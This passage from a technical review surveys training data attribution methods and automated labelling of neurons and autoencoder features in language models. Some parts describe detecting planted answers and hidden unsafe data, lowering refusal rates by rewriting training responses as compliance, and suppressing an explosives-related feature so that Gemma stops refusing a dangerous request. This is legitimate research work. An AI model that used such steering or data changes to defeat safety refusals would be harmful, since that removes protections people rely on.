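Most of the other sentences in K-FAC's top-ten lists were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, has no reflexive pronoun, but "his" refers back to the boy. Such sentences may have helped. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies in which models partly learned a missing construction from related ones, but also a third in which models learned new words only from direct examples. The researchers did not retrain without the indirectly relevant sentences, so they can't say whether these contributed.

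Subtracting the influence on the ungrammatical sentence was essential for reflexive pronouns and for words that need a negation. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the grammatical sentence alone, the removed sentences no longer stood out. Real outputs don't come with a matched counterpart, so someone investigating a flattering reply would first have to write a version that differs only in the flattery.

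### Why facts are harder to trace

Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the test with facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". They removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, and for less common names they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first for all three phrasings of the question.

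The model trained on general text got about 113 of the 601 facts with at least ten supporting sentences right, and the filtered model got only 52 of those wrong. The filtered model also got about 30 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain these gains by the loss of competing answers. Without "Warsaw", for instance, the model may be more likely to choose "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Chance may also play a part, since the two models saw their data in different orders and there was only one run of each. If some of the 52 facts were lost by chance, the removed sentences were not their source, and no attribution method could have scored well on them.

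At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names, and at most 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the method scales all gradients to the same length, giving very short texts more weight.

These figures understate how much of the removed data the methods found. A sentence counted as a success only if it contained both names, but the filter had also removed sentences with just one name if that name was uncommon. So some of the sentences counted as misses were part of the data whose removal had erased the fact.

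### Keyword search as a rival

BM25, the keyword-search formula, did surprisingly well on grammar. It found sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly, since the two sentences in each pair differ only in the word to search for. It matched the best influence method on "which" questions and did worse on the other two constructions. It also did worse on facts, because comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the country names to search for. Its results improved substantially when the search used the whole correct sentence.

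Chang and colleagues found a difference in pretraining between passages that state a fact and passages that affect the prediction. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues, shows the same difference in fine-tuned models. One of its tests used a training set of 6,708 examples, which included ten supporting examples for each of 285 facts. For Llama 3.1-8B, BM25 ranked 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS, which compares gradients after adjusting for the optimiser, ranked fewer than 4% that high.

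Yet when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples and retrained the model, it answered only 29% of the questions correctly after the LESS removals, compared with 39% after the BM25 removals. The LESS removals also did more damage in two smaller models. LESS may have found examples that affect the model's answers but don't state the fact. Some of them may only have taught the model how to fill in a blank, in which case removing them would hurt every answer.

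Jiao and colleagues suspected that the test favoured keyword search, so they designed another in which matching words help less. They took training questions that had one of 20 answers, such as Microsoft, and in half of them consistently replaced the answer with a wrong one, such as Google. They chose queries to which the fine-tuned model always gave the planted wrong answer, and used each method to look for the altered examples. The table shows the share of altered examples that each method placed in its top 50. It also shows how often the planted answer remained after they removed the top ten examples for each altered answer and retrained the model.

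| Method | Llama 3.2-1B, found | Llama 3.2-1B, answer remains | Llama 3.1-8B, found | Llama 3.1-8B, answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23.6% | 22.2% | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of activations | 55.2% | 28.3% | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Product of gradients | 46.5% | 24.1% | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| Cosine between gradients | 58.4% | 10.2% | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 57.3% | 14.8% | 49.1% | 23.0% |
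| EK-FAC | 48.5% | 14.8% | too expensive | too expensive |

On the larger model, the activation method and the gradient cosine found almost the same share of the altered examples, but removing their top ten had very different effects. Checking whether a method finds relevant examples is therefore a poor substitute for retraining without them. The results include no comparison with random removals, and the chosen queries had all produced the planted answer beforehand, so some answers would probably have changed after any retraining. This makes the differences between methods more informative than the overall drop in planted answers.

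Attribution methods can also confuse examples that share a subject but train opposite behaviour. In another *DATE-LM* test, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. With Pythia-1B, LESS scored an average of 0.70 at finding them, where 1 is perfect. When the data also contained safe refusals of unsafe requests, its score fell to 0.52 because it ranked many refusals as unsafe. The score for Wildguard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

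Without the added refusals, removing the top 30 examples chosen by LESS gave a lower rate of unsafe answers than removing those chosen by Wildguard or two other methods, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. But the measurements were noisy. In one combination, the rate was higher after the LESS removals (42%) than with nothing removed (38.7%).

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

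Broader behaviours have been harder to change by removing examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they did poorly in most settings. The researchers blamed fine-tuning that may not have converged and errors in approximating the curvature. Their more basic objection was that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

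Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, separated the choice of examples from how they are then used. They studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, such as when AI will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on this behaviour in four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. One top-ranked example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a response declining to give one.

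They then took the 2.5% of examples that supposedly helped the behaviour most and the 2.5% that supposedly harmed it most. In separate runs, they deleted each set, doubled its weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the responses. They retrained from the same base model each time, with the data in the same order. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples.

Doubling the weight of the helpful examples or deleting the harmful ones had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes made the model decline less often. Both changes should have made it decline more often if the influence scores were right. Larger changes in weight didn't produce a clearer pattern. Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The model declined more often after training on responses rewritten to decline, and less often after training on ones rewritten to answer anyway. Both shifts were larger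 than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples.

They found a similar contrast when they attributed refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A higher score means a safer model, and the unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the training data | Supposedly helpful examples | Supposedly harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
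| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the supposedly harmful ones made it slightly safer. Only rewriting responses as compliance had a large effect, and its advantage over rewriting random examples wasn't consistent. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting the helpful examples as compliance lowered the score to 0.334, compared with 0.346 for random ones. Rewriting the helpful examples as refusals also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

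Rewriting the responses teaches the model something new, so its success doesn't prove that the original responses caused the behaviour. Luo and colleagues make this distinction themselves. Their results suggest that influence functions can find questions closely related to a behaviour, and that changing the answers to those questions is an efficient way to alter it. But if the model declines to answer because of these examples, deleting them should change that behaviour, and here it mostly didn't.

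The planted facts in *DATE-LM* were much easier to remove. They came from a small, known set of examples, whereas a model can learn to decline or refuse from many other examples, and perhaps from pretraining.

### How far methods agree

If several methods that work differently produced the same list of examples, that would be some reason to trust it. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's activations, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 random documents in each case.

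Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. Rankings within a family agreed more, but often only moderately. Even two gradient-based methods could have almost no rank correlation if only one corrected for curvature.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family were consistently right more than 75% of the time, and the only pairs from different families to exceed 65% matched a method based on shared words with one based on embeddings. The curvature-corrected method did agree well with the other gradient methods on this test. However, the test fits a separate prediction rule for each query, so two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would get a perfect score. In attribution, such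 a reversal would be a serious disagreement, because it would swap the examples that supported an output with those that worked against it.

The families of methods measure similarity differently. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template. Gradient and activation methods sometimes grouped safety refusals with questions about the model's knowledge cutoff, though the two have little in common except the kind of response they call for. Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise against narrowing the search with a low-compute method unless it belongs to the same family as the high-compute method that follows. The common practice of filtering by shared words before computing influence goes against this advice.

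The study measures whether the lists agree, not whether they are accurate, so it doesn't show which list is right. But for any single list someone reports, another reasonable method would probably produce a different one.

### When many documents teach the same thing

Two documents that teach the same fact can each have a leave-one-out effect of zero, and influence functions have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ records how strongly a model has learned a fact, from 0 to 1. Each of $k$ copies of a document pulls $\theta$ towards 1, and the rest of the training data pulls it towards 0 with the strength of one copy. The total loss is

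$$\frac{k}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\theta^2$$

which is lowest at $\theta = k/(k+1)$. With nine copies, $\theta$ is 0.9. Removing one copy lowers it to 0.889, and removing all nine lowers it to 0. The influence formula predicts a drop of 0.01 for each copy, so the nine predictions add up to 0.09, a tenth of the real joint effect. With 99 copies, the real joint effect is 0.99 and the predictions add up to only about 0.01. The more often the data repeat the fact, the less influence the copies appear to have, even in total.

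Datamodels work for a training example that has two copies in the data, but not for one that has many. If any one of $k$ copies is enough to produce the behaviour, each copy gets a weight of $(1/2)^{k-1}$, which is only about 0.002 for ten copies.

Real training data can be very repetitive. Sindlinger and colleagues started with 341 million sentences of public text, and only 163 million remained after they deleted exact repeats. They deleted them because attribution handles duplicates badly, so their results may be better than the same methods would achieve on ordinary data. Deleting exact repeats leaves paraphrases in place, and a model can learn the same fact from those.

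In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), Dai and Gifford studied how a single training example's effect on an image generator changes with the amount of training data. They trained the generator's components on different but overlapping parts of the training set. To find out what the generator would have produced without a particular image, they switched off the components trained on it. This requires no retraining, so they could test the removal of every training image in turn.

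As the training set grew, it became harder to attribute an output to any single image, and some outputs had no single source. Dai and Gifford (*Nature Communications*, August 2026) call this trend attribution decay. The result may not apply to other models, because developers don't normally build generators from components trained on separate parts of the data, and combining many components could weaken the effect of one image. Language models also learn from text, where the same fact can appear in many different wordings.

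### Groups of examples and memorised text

A behaviour can depend on the training data even if it doesn't depend on any one example. In Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar test, models trained without a whole class of sentences got many more sentences wrong. MAGIC can also predict the effect of removing small random groups of examples. Attribution decay therefore limits how well outputs can be traced to single examples, but groups may still have large effects.

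Finding the right group of examples is hard because a thousand examples have $2^{1000}$ subsets, far too many to test. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores can miss a group of interchangeable examples, because each one has a low score. Researchers usually define groups by topic, source or grammatical form instead, but this requires them to suspect the cause before they look for it.

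Memorised text is easier to trace. If a model repeats a distinctive passage that occurs in only one training document, no other copies share the influence, and an exact search can find the document. In *DATE-LM*, too, removing ten well-chosen examples for each altered answer almost eliminated these planted answers in the larger model. If a passage is widely copied, a researcher may be able to trace the output to the full set of copies, but not to one of them.

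For most other behaviour, a short list of documents accounts for very little of the total influence. If each of the top 500 documents in a sample of 5 million had 100 times the average influence, together they would account for only 1% of the total. Deleting them might well have no noticeable effect, even if every influence score were correct.

A list of the most influential documents can still suggest which kind of document matters. Ruis and colleagues' lists suggest that models learn to calculate slopes from documents that demonstrate the method. To test this, a developer could remove all such documents from the pretraining data, including those with low influence scores, and train a new model. If the explanation is right, the new model should do worse at slope questions than both the original model and a model trained with the same number of other mathematical documents removed instead.

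## How a language model writes and scores a label

Most automatic labelling methods follow the general procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used on GPT-2. They change one or two steps, usually because those steps tended to produce labels that were too narrow or too broad.

### The original procedure

The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, the subject model, over tens of thousands of short excerpts and recorded how strongly each neuron fired on every token. For each neuron, they picked the excerpts with the highest activations and rescaled these to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4, the explainer, received the excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its rescaled activation, and wrote a short label for the neuron. Atkinson and Feucht note that strongly activating excerpts worked better for this than random ones.

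GPT-4 was also the scorer. It received the label and new excerpts without their activations, and predicted a number for each token. The prediction is an average of the possible numbers, weighted by GPT-4's probabilities, so a 70% probability for 8 and 30% for 10 gives 8.6. The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $s_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

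Suppose the true activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 4, 0 and the predictions are 0, 2, 10, 0, 0, 0. Both lists have a mean of 2, so

$$r = \frac{56}{\sqrt{56 \times 80}} \approx 0.84$$

That is a high score for a label that missed the weaker of the two activations entirely and wrongly predicted activation on the second token. The third token, where the neuron fires most strongly, accounts for 48 of the 56 in the numerator. Predicting equal activation on the two active tokens and none elsewhere would score 0.93. Multiplying every prediction by ten would leave the score unchanged.

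A label's score also depends on which excerpts are used to test it. Neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample contains few activations to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. These scores mainly reflect how well a label describes the strongest activations.

A correlation doesn't show whether the errors in a label matter to the subject model. OpenAI also proposed ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the subject model runs:

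$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m_s(x),\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m_\mu(x),\, m(x))\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $m_s(x)$ is its output with the neuron's activations replaced by the predicted ones, and $m_\mu(x)$ is its output with the neuron fixed at its average activation. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If fixing the neuron at its average changes the output by 0.02 and using the predictions changes it by 0.005, the score is 0.75. Ablation scoring takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly relied on the correlation, which tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

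*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average simulation score of only 0.151 for GPT-2's neurons. Scores were lower in later layers and for larger subject models, and people wrote better labels than GPT-4. OpenAI could raise the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, running them through GPT-2 and revising the label to fit the results.

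GPT-4's limitations explain only part of the low scores. In another experiment, OpenAI started from random directions in one layer's activation space, labelled each direction, adjusted it to fit the label's predictions better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718 on the mixed excerpts, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. The gap probably overstates the improvement because the search optimised the score itself, but some directions are clearly much easier to describe than a typical neuron.

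### Detection and fuzzing

Huang and colleagues applied a stricter standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). A label had to pick out all the texts that activate a neuron and no others, and by this standard even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates.

The standard's two parts are recall, the share of activating texts that the label covers, and precision, the share of the texts it covers that activate the unit. EleutherAI illustrates the difference with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall but poor precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but doesn't cover "stop" after "won't". Simulation scores favour the first label because the feature fires in most of the test excerpts that contain "stop".

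EleutherAI's software library, Delphi, uses yes-or-no questions instead of predictions of exact activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that this loses little information. A typical autoencoder feature is active in under 0.1% of the text, so predicting its activations mostly means predicting whether it is active at all.

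Delphi first collects a feature's activations over 10 million tokens of web text. It then shows the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after each passage. In the main experiments, the explainer and the scorer were both Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

In detection, the scorer reads the label and five unmarked passages in random order, then outputs 1 for each passage in which it predicts the feature fires and 0 for the rest. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. EleutherAI made the incorrectly marked examples by marking random inactive tokens in passages that did activate the feature. Both tests use less than a fifth of the tokens that simulation needs.

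The two tests catch different faults. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled "verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as the right kind of token. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because almost any passage contains such a verb. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of the address activated the feature.

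Delphi includes two other tests of this type. Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query and checks whether a small embedding model places activating passages closer to it than other passages. Surprisal scoring uses the fact that a good label should make the text easier to predict. For a passage $x$ and a label $z$, it computes

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

where $z_0$ is the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the probability that this difference is larger for a random activating passage than for a random non-activating one.

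Paulo and colleagues compared each score with people's ratings of how well 81 labels fitted their passages. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32). But in EleutherAI's earlier fuzzing experiments, the scorer usually failed to notice that the wrong tokens were marked.

### Results on autoencoder features

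The table shows the median share of passages that the scorer judged correctly. Half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing gives about 0.5.

| Labels | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |

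Labels for real features are clearly better than chance, and features from the larger Gemma autoencoder are slightly easier to label. Neurons scored lower than features in both models. With a typical Gemma label, the scorer still gets about a quarter of the passages wrong.

A better explainer doesn't seem to help much. On the same Gemma features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored 0.75 on both tests, and a person's scored 0.75 and 0.74. Only the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did noticeably worse, scoring 0.70 on both. Showing the explainer 60 passages instead of 40, or having it reason step by step, didn't raise the scores. Since a person and two strong models all scored about the same, the scores are probably limited by the passages they see, the scorer, or the features themselves.

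### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Strongly activating examples are easy to summarise, but they can be unrepresentative. One of Gemma's features fires on "buffer" in its various senses, and more weakly on words such as "buff" and "Buffy". The explainer was first given only the strongest examples and wrote a label about things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, its label also covered the weaker cases, and the score rose to 0.93.

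Weak examples can also obscure a pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, the label written from the strongest examples was accurate and scored 0.89 on detection, while the label written from examples across the whole range was a vague one about prepositions, articles and possession and scored 0.54. Overall, though, Paulo and colleagues found that sampling evenly across the range raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77 and the median detection score from 0.72 to 0.74. This small gain shows up only because they also tested the labels on weak activations, since a test on the strongest examples alone would have favoured the narrow labels.

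Labels that are too broad are harder to catch because random passages rarely include the cases they get wrong. Suppose the test set for the "stop" feature has 100 activating passages, half with "don't" and half with "won't", and 100 random passages, only one of which contains "stop". The broad label, "the word 'stop'", gets 199 of the 200 right (99.5%), while the narrow label, "'stop' after 'don't'", gets 75%. If all 100 non-activating passages instead contain "stop" in other phrases, such as "bus stop", the broad label falls to 50% and ranks below the narrow one, which stays at 75%.

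Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, chose non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones, which exposed biases in existing labelling methods. They also improved the labels by allowing several components in each, to cover features with more than one meaning, and by refining them through a branching series of revisions. EleutherAI tried drawing near misses from passages that activate features whose directions are close to that of the feature being tested.

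In generation scoring, a model reads the label and writes ten test passages that should activate the feature. This shows that the "stop" label is too broad, since most sentences with "stop" don't activate the feature. It doesn't reveal that the "don't stop" label is too narrow, because every sentence with "don't stop" does activate it. EleutherAI found that for many labels, none of the passages activated the feature, either because the label left out necessary context or because the model wrote poor examples.

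Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar method called SASC, which scores a label by how many standard deviations the activation rises on the generated text. Its developers tested it on artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew, and it recovered 88% of them. The figure fell to about 67% when they added a lot of noise or restricted the text it could search. Tests like this allow labels to be checked against a known answer, but real features may be much messier than artificial ones.

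### Labels based on a unit's effect on the output

Some features are hard to explain from the inputs that activate them alone. EleutherAI examined one in the small model Pythia that fired on a mixture of function words and punctuation marks. Llama identified a pattern only when also given the tokens that the feature made more likely, which included "her", "she" and "herself". The feature promotes female pronouns, and it fires where one might come next.

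Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use two ways to find such tokens. The first, VocabProj, needs no input text. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix $W_U$, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction $d$ by the same matrix:

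$$\text{token scores} = W_U\, d$$

The explainer then writes a label from the tokens with the highest scores. This assumes that the feature acts directly on the output. A feature in an early layer may instead work mainly through the layers after it. The second method, TokenChange, avoids this assumption by strengthening the feature while the model runs and recording which tokens become more likely.

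Output-based labels predicted a feature's effect on the output better than labels based on activating passages. A combination of the two kinds did best on both input and output tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output-based labels to find activating inputs for features that researchers had considered "dead" because no text had previously activated them.

Paulo and colleagues developed a matching test, intervention scoring. The subject model continues a set of prompts, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A scorer then judges how likely the label is as a description of each continuation:

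$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the feature strengthened})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

If strengthening the feature raises the probability of the label from 1% to 8%, the score is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. Strengthening any feature enough could make the model produce the same few words every time, which would be easy to describe. The test therefore strengthens each feature until the output probabilities change by the same amount for every feature.

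In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One feature scored only 0.6 on detection but reliably led the model to write words about reputation. Some features that look meaningless in ordinary labelling are therefore easy to describe by their effects. Intervention scores were low in early layers, where a feature is many layers before the output.

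### Training an explainer

General-purpose models are not trained to write labels, so Choi and colleagues at Transluce trained an explainer model to label the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because checking a label is easier than writing a good one, the explainer writes many candidate labels for each neuron, seeing different examples each time, and a scorer picks the best.

Candidate labels for the same neuron can have very different scores. For one neuron, four of the five labels, including "official documentation" and mentions of stability, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, which described the neuron as firing on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

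Scoring so many candidates with a large model would be too slow, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly from a label and a text. They then trained the explainer on the highest-scoring labels. Fifty candidates from the trained explainer were as good as about 150 from the untrained one. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores, which they attribute to less variety among the candidates.

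They also labelled each neuron twice, once for its most positive activations and once for its most negative, which the design of Llama's neurons allows. One neuron activated most positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra", and most negatively on mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest.

On 100 random neurons, the trained explainer's labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The explainer had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert, who could see the scores and revise, made about three. The scorer had also learned from labels similar to the explainer's. When a Llama 3.1 70B with no training for this task did the scoring, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The explainer still scored higher, but much of the labels' apparent quality disappeared. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained scorer may learn links between labels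 and activations that people can't understand.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do without example passages altogether. They add a feature's direction to a language model's activations while it reads a fixed request for an explanation, and train the model to respond with the feature's label. At each position in part of the request, the activations $h$ become

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

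where $d$ is the feature's direction, $n$ is the average length of the activation vectors and $\alpha$ sets the strength, usually 0.2. Only the layers after this point change during training. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, a public database of neurons and features, after another model has filtered out the unreliable ones.

After training on 48,000 labels, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model agreed with the Neuronpedia label for 52.3% of a broad sample of new features, up from 1.6% without training. Agreement was 80.5% for features that the autoencoder's own training prioritised. Smaller models did much worse, as did versions given features from later layers, which leave fewer layers to process the direction.

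The trained model also worked on a second autoencoder for the same layer without further training, so labelling a new autoencoder no longer requires searching a large body of text. When Meng and colleagues added two directions at once, one for "love and enthusiasm" and one for coffee, the model's output was "love of coffee".

Agreement with a reference label doesn't prove that a label is correct, because the references were written from activating passages and the model may have learned to reproduce their mistakes. A label can also differ from its reference without being wrong. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was about lasting and eternal states, while SAEVerbalizer answered "forever", the token that activated the feature most strongly in every example.

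### Agents that test their own labels

An agent can run experiments to label a neuron instead of relying only on the examples it is given. MAIA, an early agent for image models, could retrieve the images that most activated a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones and use the results to choose its next test. According to Atkinson and Feucht, its developers tested it on artificial neurons with known meanings. Human judges clearly preferred its labels to those of the captioning model by Hernandez and colleagues, and slightly preferred them to labels written by people.

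*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its system, InterpAgent, keeps several competing labels for each feature. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not, and runs them all through the subject model. It then ranks the labels on seven measures, including versions of detection, fuzzing and surprisal, and averages the ranks. The agent looks at where a label did worst and revises it to fix that weakness. For instance, a low detection score suggests that the label is too broad.

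For one feature, the initial label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. After testing, all the revised labels added that the text was informal French. For another feature, labels about code and equations were still about as good after testing as labels about medical research. In such a case, InterpAgent marks the feature as having several meanings and lists the competing labels, whereas a one-shot explainer would give only one.

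Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each initial label with four revisions. A revision ranked first for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. These results alone are weak evidence that revising helps, because a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five labels were equally good and the ranking were random. The true chance level is hard to determine because the revisions resemble one another.

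Another problem is that the same measures guide the revisions and determine the winning label. InterpAgent's version of fuzzing is also flawed. It marks one or two random tokens in an activating text and credits the label when the scorer answers that they are correctly marked. For a precise label, the correct answer would usually be no, which earns no credit.

InterpAgent can also start from a topic instead of a feature. Given groups of prompts, such as texts in Spanish and texts in other languages, it looks for features that are significantly more active in one group, and another model discards most of the candidates. This helps when a researcher knows which behaviour to study but not which features to examine. When a user asked for features related to explosives, InterpAgent found a relevant direction. Suppressing that direction made Gemma stop refusing a dangerous request, though Gemma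 still refused an unrelated illegal one. The published demonstration covers only a few prompts.

### Scoring features without labels

A low score for a label can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or that the explainer missed it. The score also depends on the prompt, the number of examples and the form of the label, which makes it hard to compare autoencoders fairly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, assess features without labels. They count a feature as interpretable if someone who has seen passages that activate it can tell which other passages do, even without being able to put the pattern into words.

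Their main test is intruder detection. A person or a model sees four passages that activate the feature and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick the intruder. In the activating passages, the active tokens are marked. The intruder has about the same number of random tokens marked, so the marks don't reveal which passage it is. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 autoencoder features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Their scores had a correlation of 0.83 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Features mostly scored higher with the human judges than with Claude, so Claude wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see.

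A faster version uses an embedding model to measure how much closer a new passage is, on average, to passages that activate the feature than to passages that don't. Scores from an ordinary embedding model correlated poorly with the human intruder scores, at 0.42. Training the model on marked passages raised the correlation to 0.78.

These tests can also show whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. Paulo and Belrose showed Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated a feature, four from the strongest tenth of its activations and one from the weakest. Llama picked out the weak passage 51% of the time, whereas it could only have guessed if the feature were simply on or off. With four weak passages and one strong one, it was right about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The weak passages probably have so little in common that one of them often looks like the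 odd one out. This fits with how explainers struggle when given examples from the whole range of activations.

Fuzzing scores, which depend on labels, correlated at 0.77 with the human intruder scores, while detection scores correlated at only 0.48. Fuzzing therefore ranks features much as a test without labels does. Intruder detection shares a weakness with the other tests, because its intruders come from passages that activate unrelated features. A judge can easily tell four passages with a marked "stop" from one about something else without noticing that "don't" or "won't" always comes before "stop".

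## Labelling every unit: cost, and the choice between neurons and features

A single label costs well under a cent when a general-purpose model writes it in one attempt. A whole model can have millions of units, though, and someone has to check the labels. The total cost is roughly

$$n\,p\,(t_{\text{label}} + t_{\text{score}}) + C_{\text{record}} + C_{\text{train}}$$

where $n$ is the number of units, $p$ is the price per token, and the two $t$ terms are the tokens that the explainer and the scorer read and write for each unit. $C_{\text{record}}$ is the cost of running the subject model over enough text to find where each unit is active. $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training the sparse autoencoder, which neurons don't need.

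### Labels and scores

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million features, which looks low. Their scoring costs imply a price of about 34 cents per million tokens for Llama 3.1 70B. At that price, the 1,280 tokens of example passages for each feature would cost about $435 per million features, not counting any instructions.

Scoring costs much more. The table scales up their figures for 100,000 features to a million. Each feature's label is tested on 100 passages.

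| Test | Tokens read per feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $5,900 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $6,800 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

Embedding scoring would cost about $500.

The faster form of simulation requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which companies that sell access to the strongest closed models don't provide. Researchers who can't run a scorer themselves must use the slow form, which costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing. Llama also gives lower simulation scores than Claude, though the two give similar scores on the yes-or-no tests. Paulo and colleagues therefore think the fairest comparison is between fuzzing with Llama and simulation with Claude, a 47-fold difference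 in cost.

About 14,200 of the 19,600 tokens in fuzzing are repeated text that a provider could store and reuse between requests. If reuse were free, fuzzing with Llama would cost about $1,900 per million features, and the faster form of simulation would cost about $5,900.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, paid about $5 to label 540 features and $45 to score the labels. At the same rates, a million features would cost about $9,000 to label and $83,000 to score. The sample was unusual in that every feature fired on more than 10% of the tokens in some language, which made activating passages easy to find.

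In a 2026 test, labelling with agents that run their own experiments cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those rates, labelling a million features would cost $390,000 to $1.7 million.

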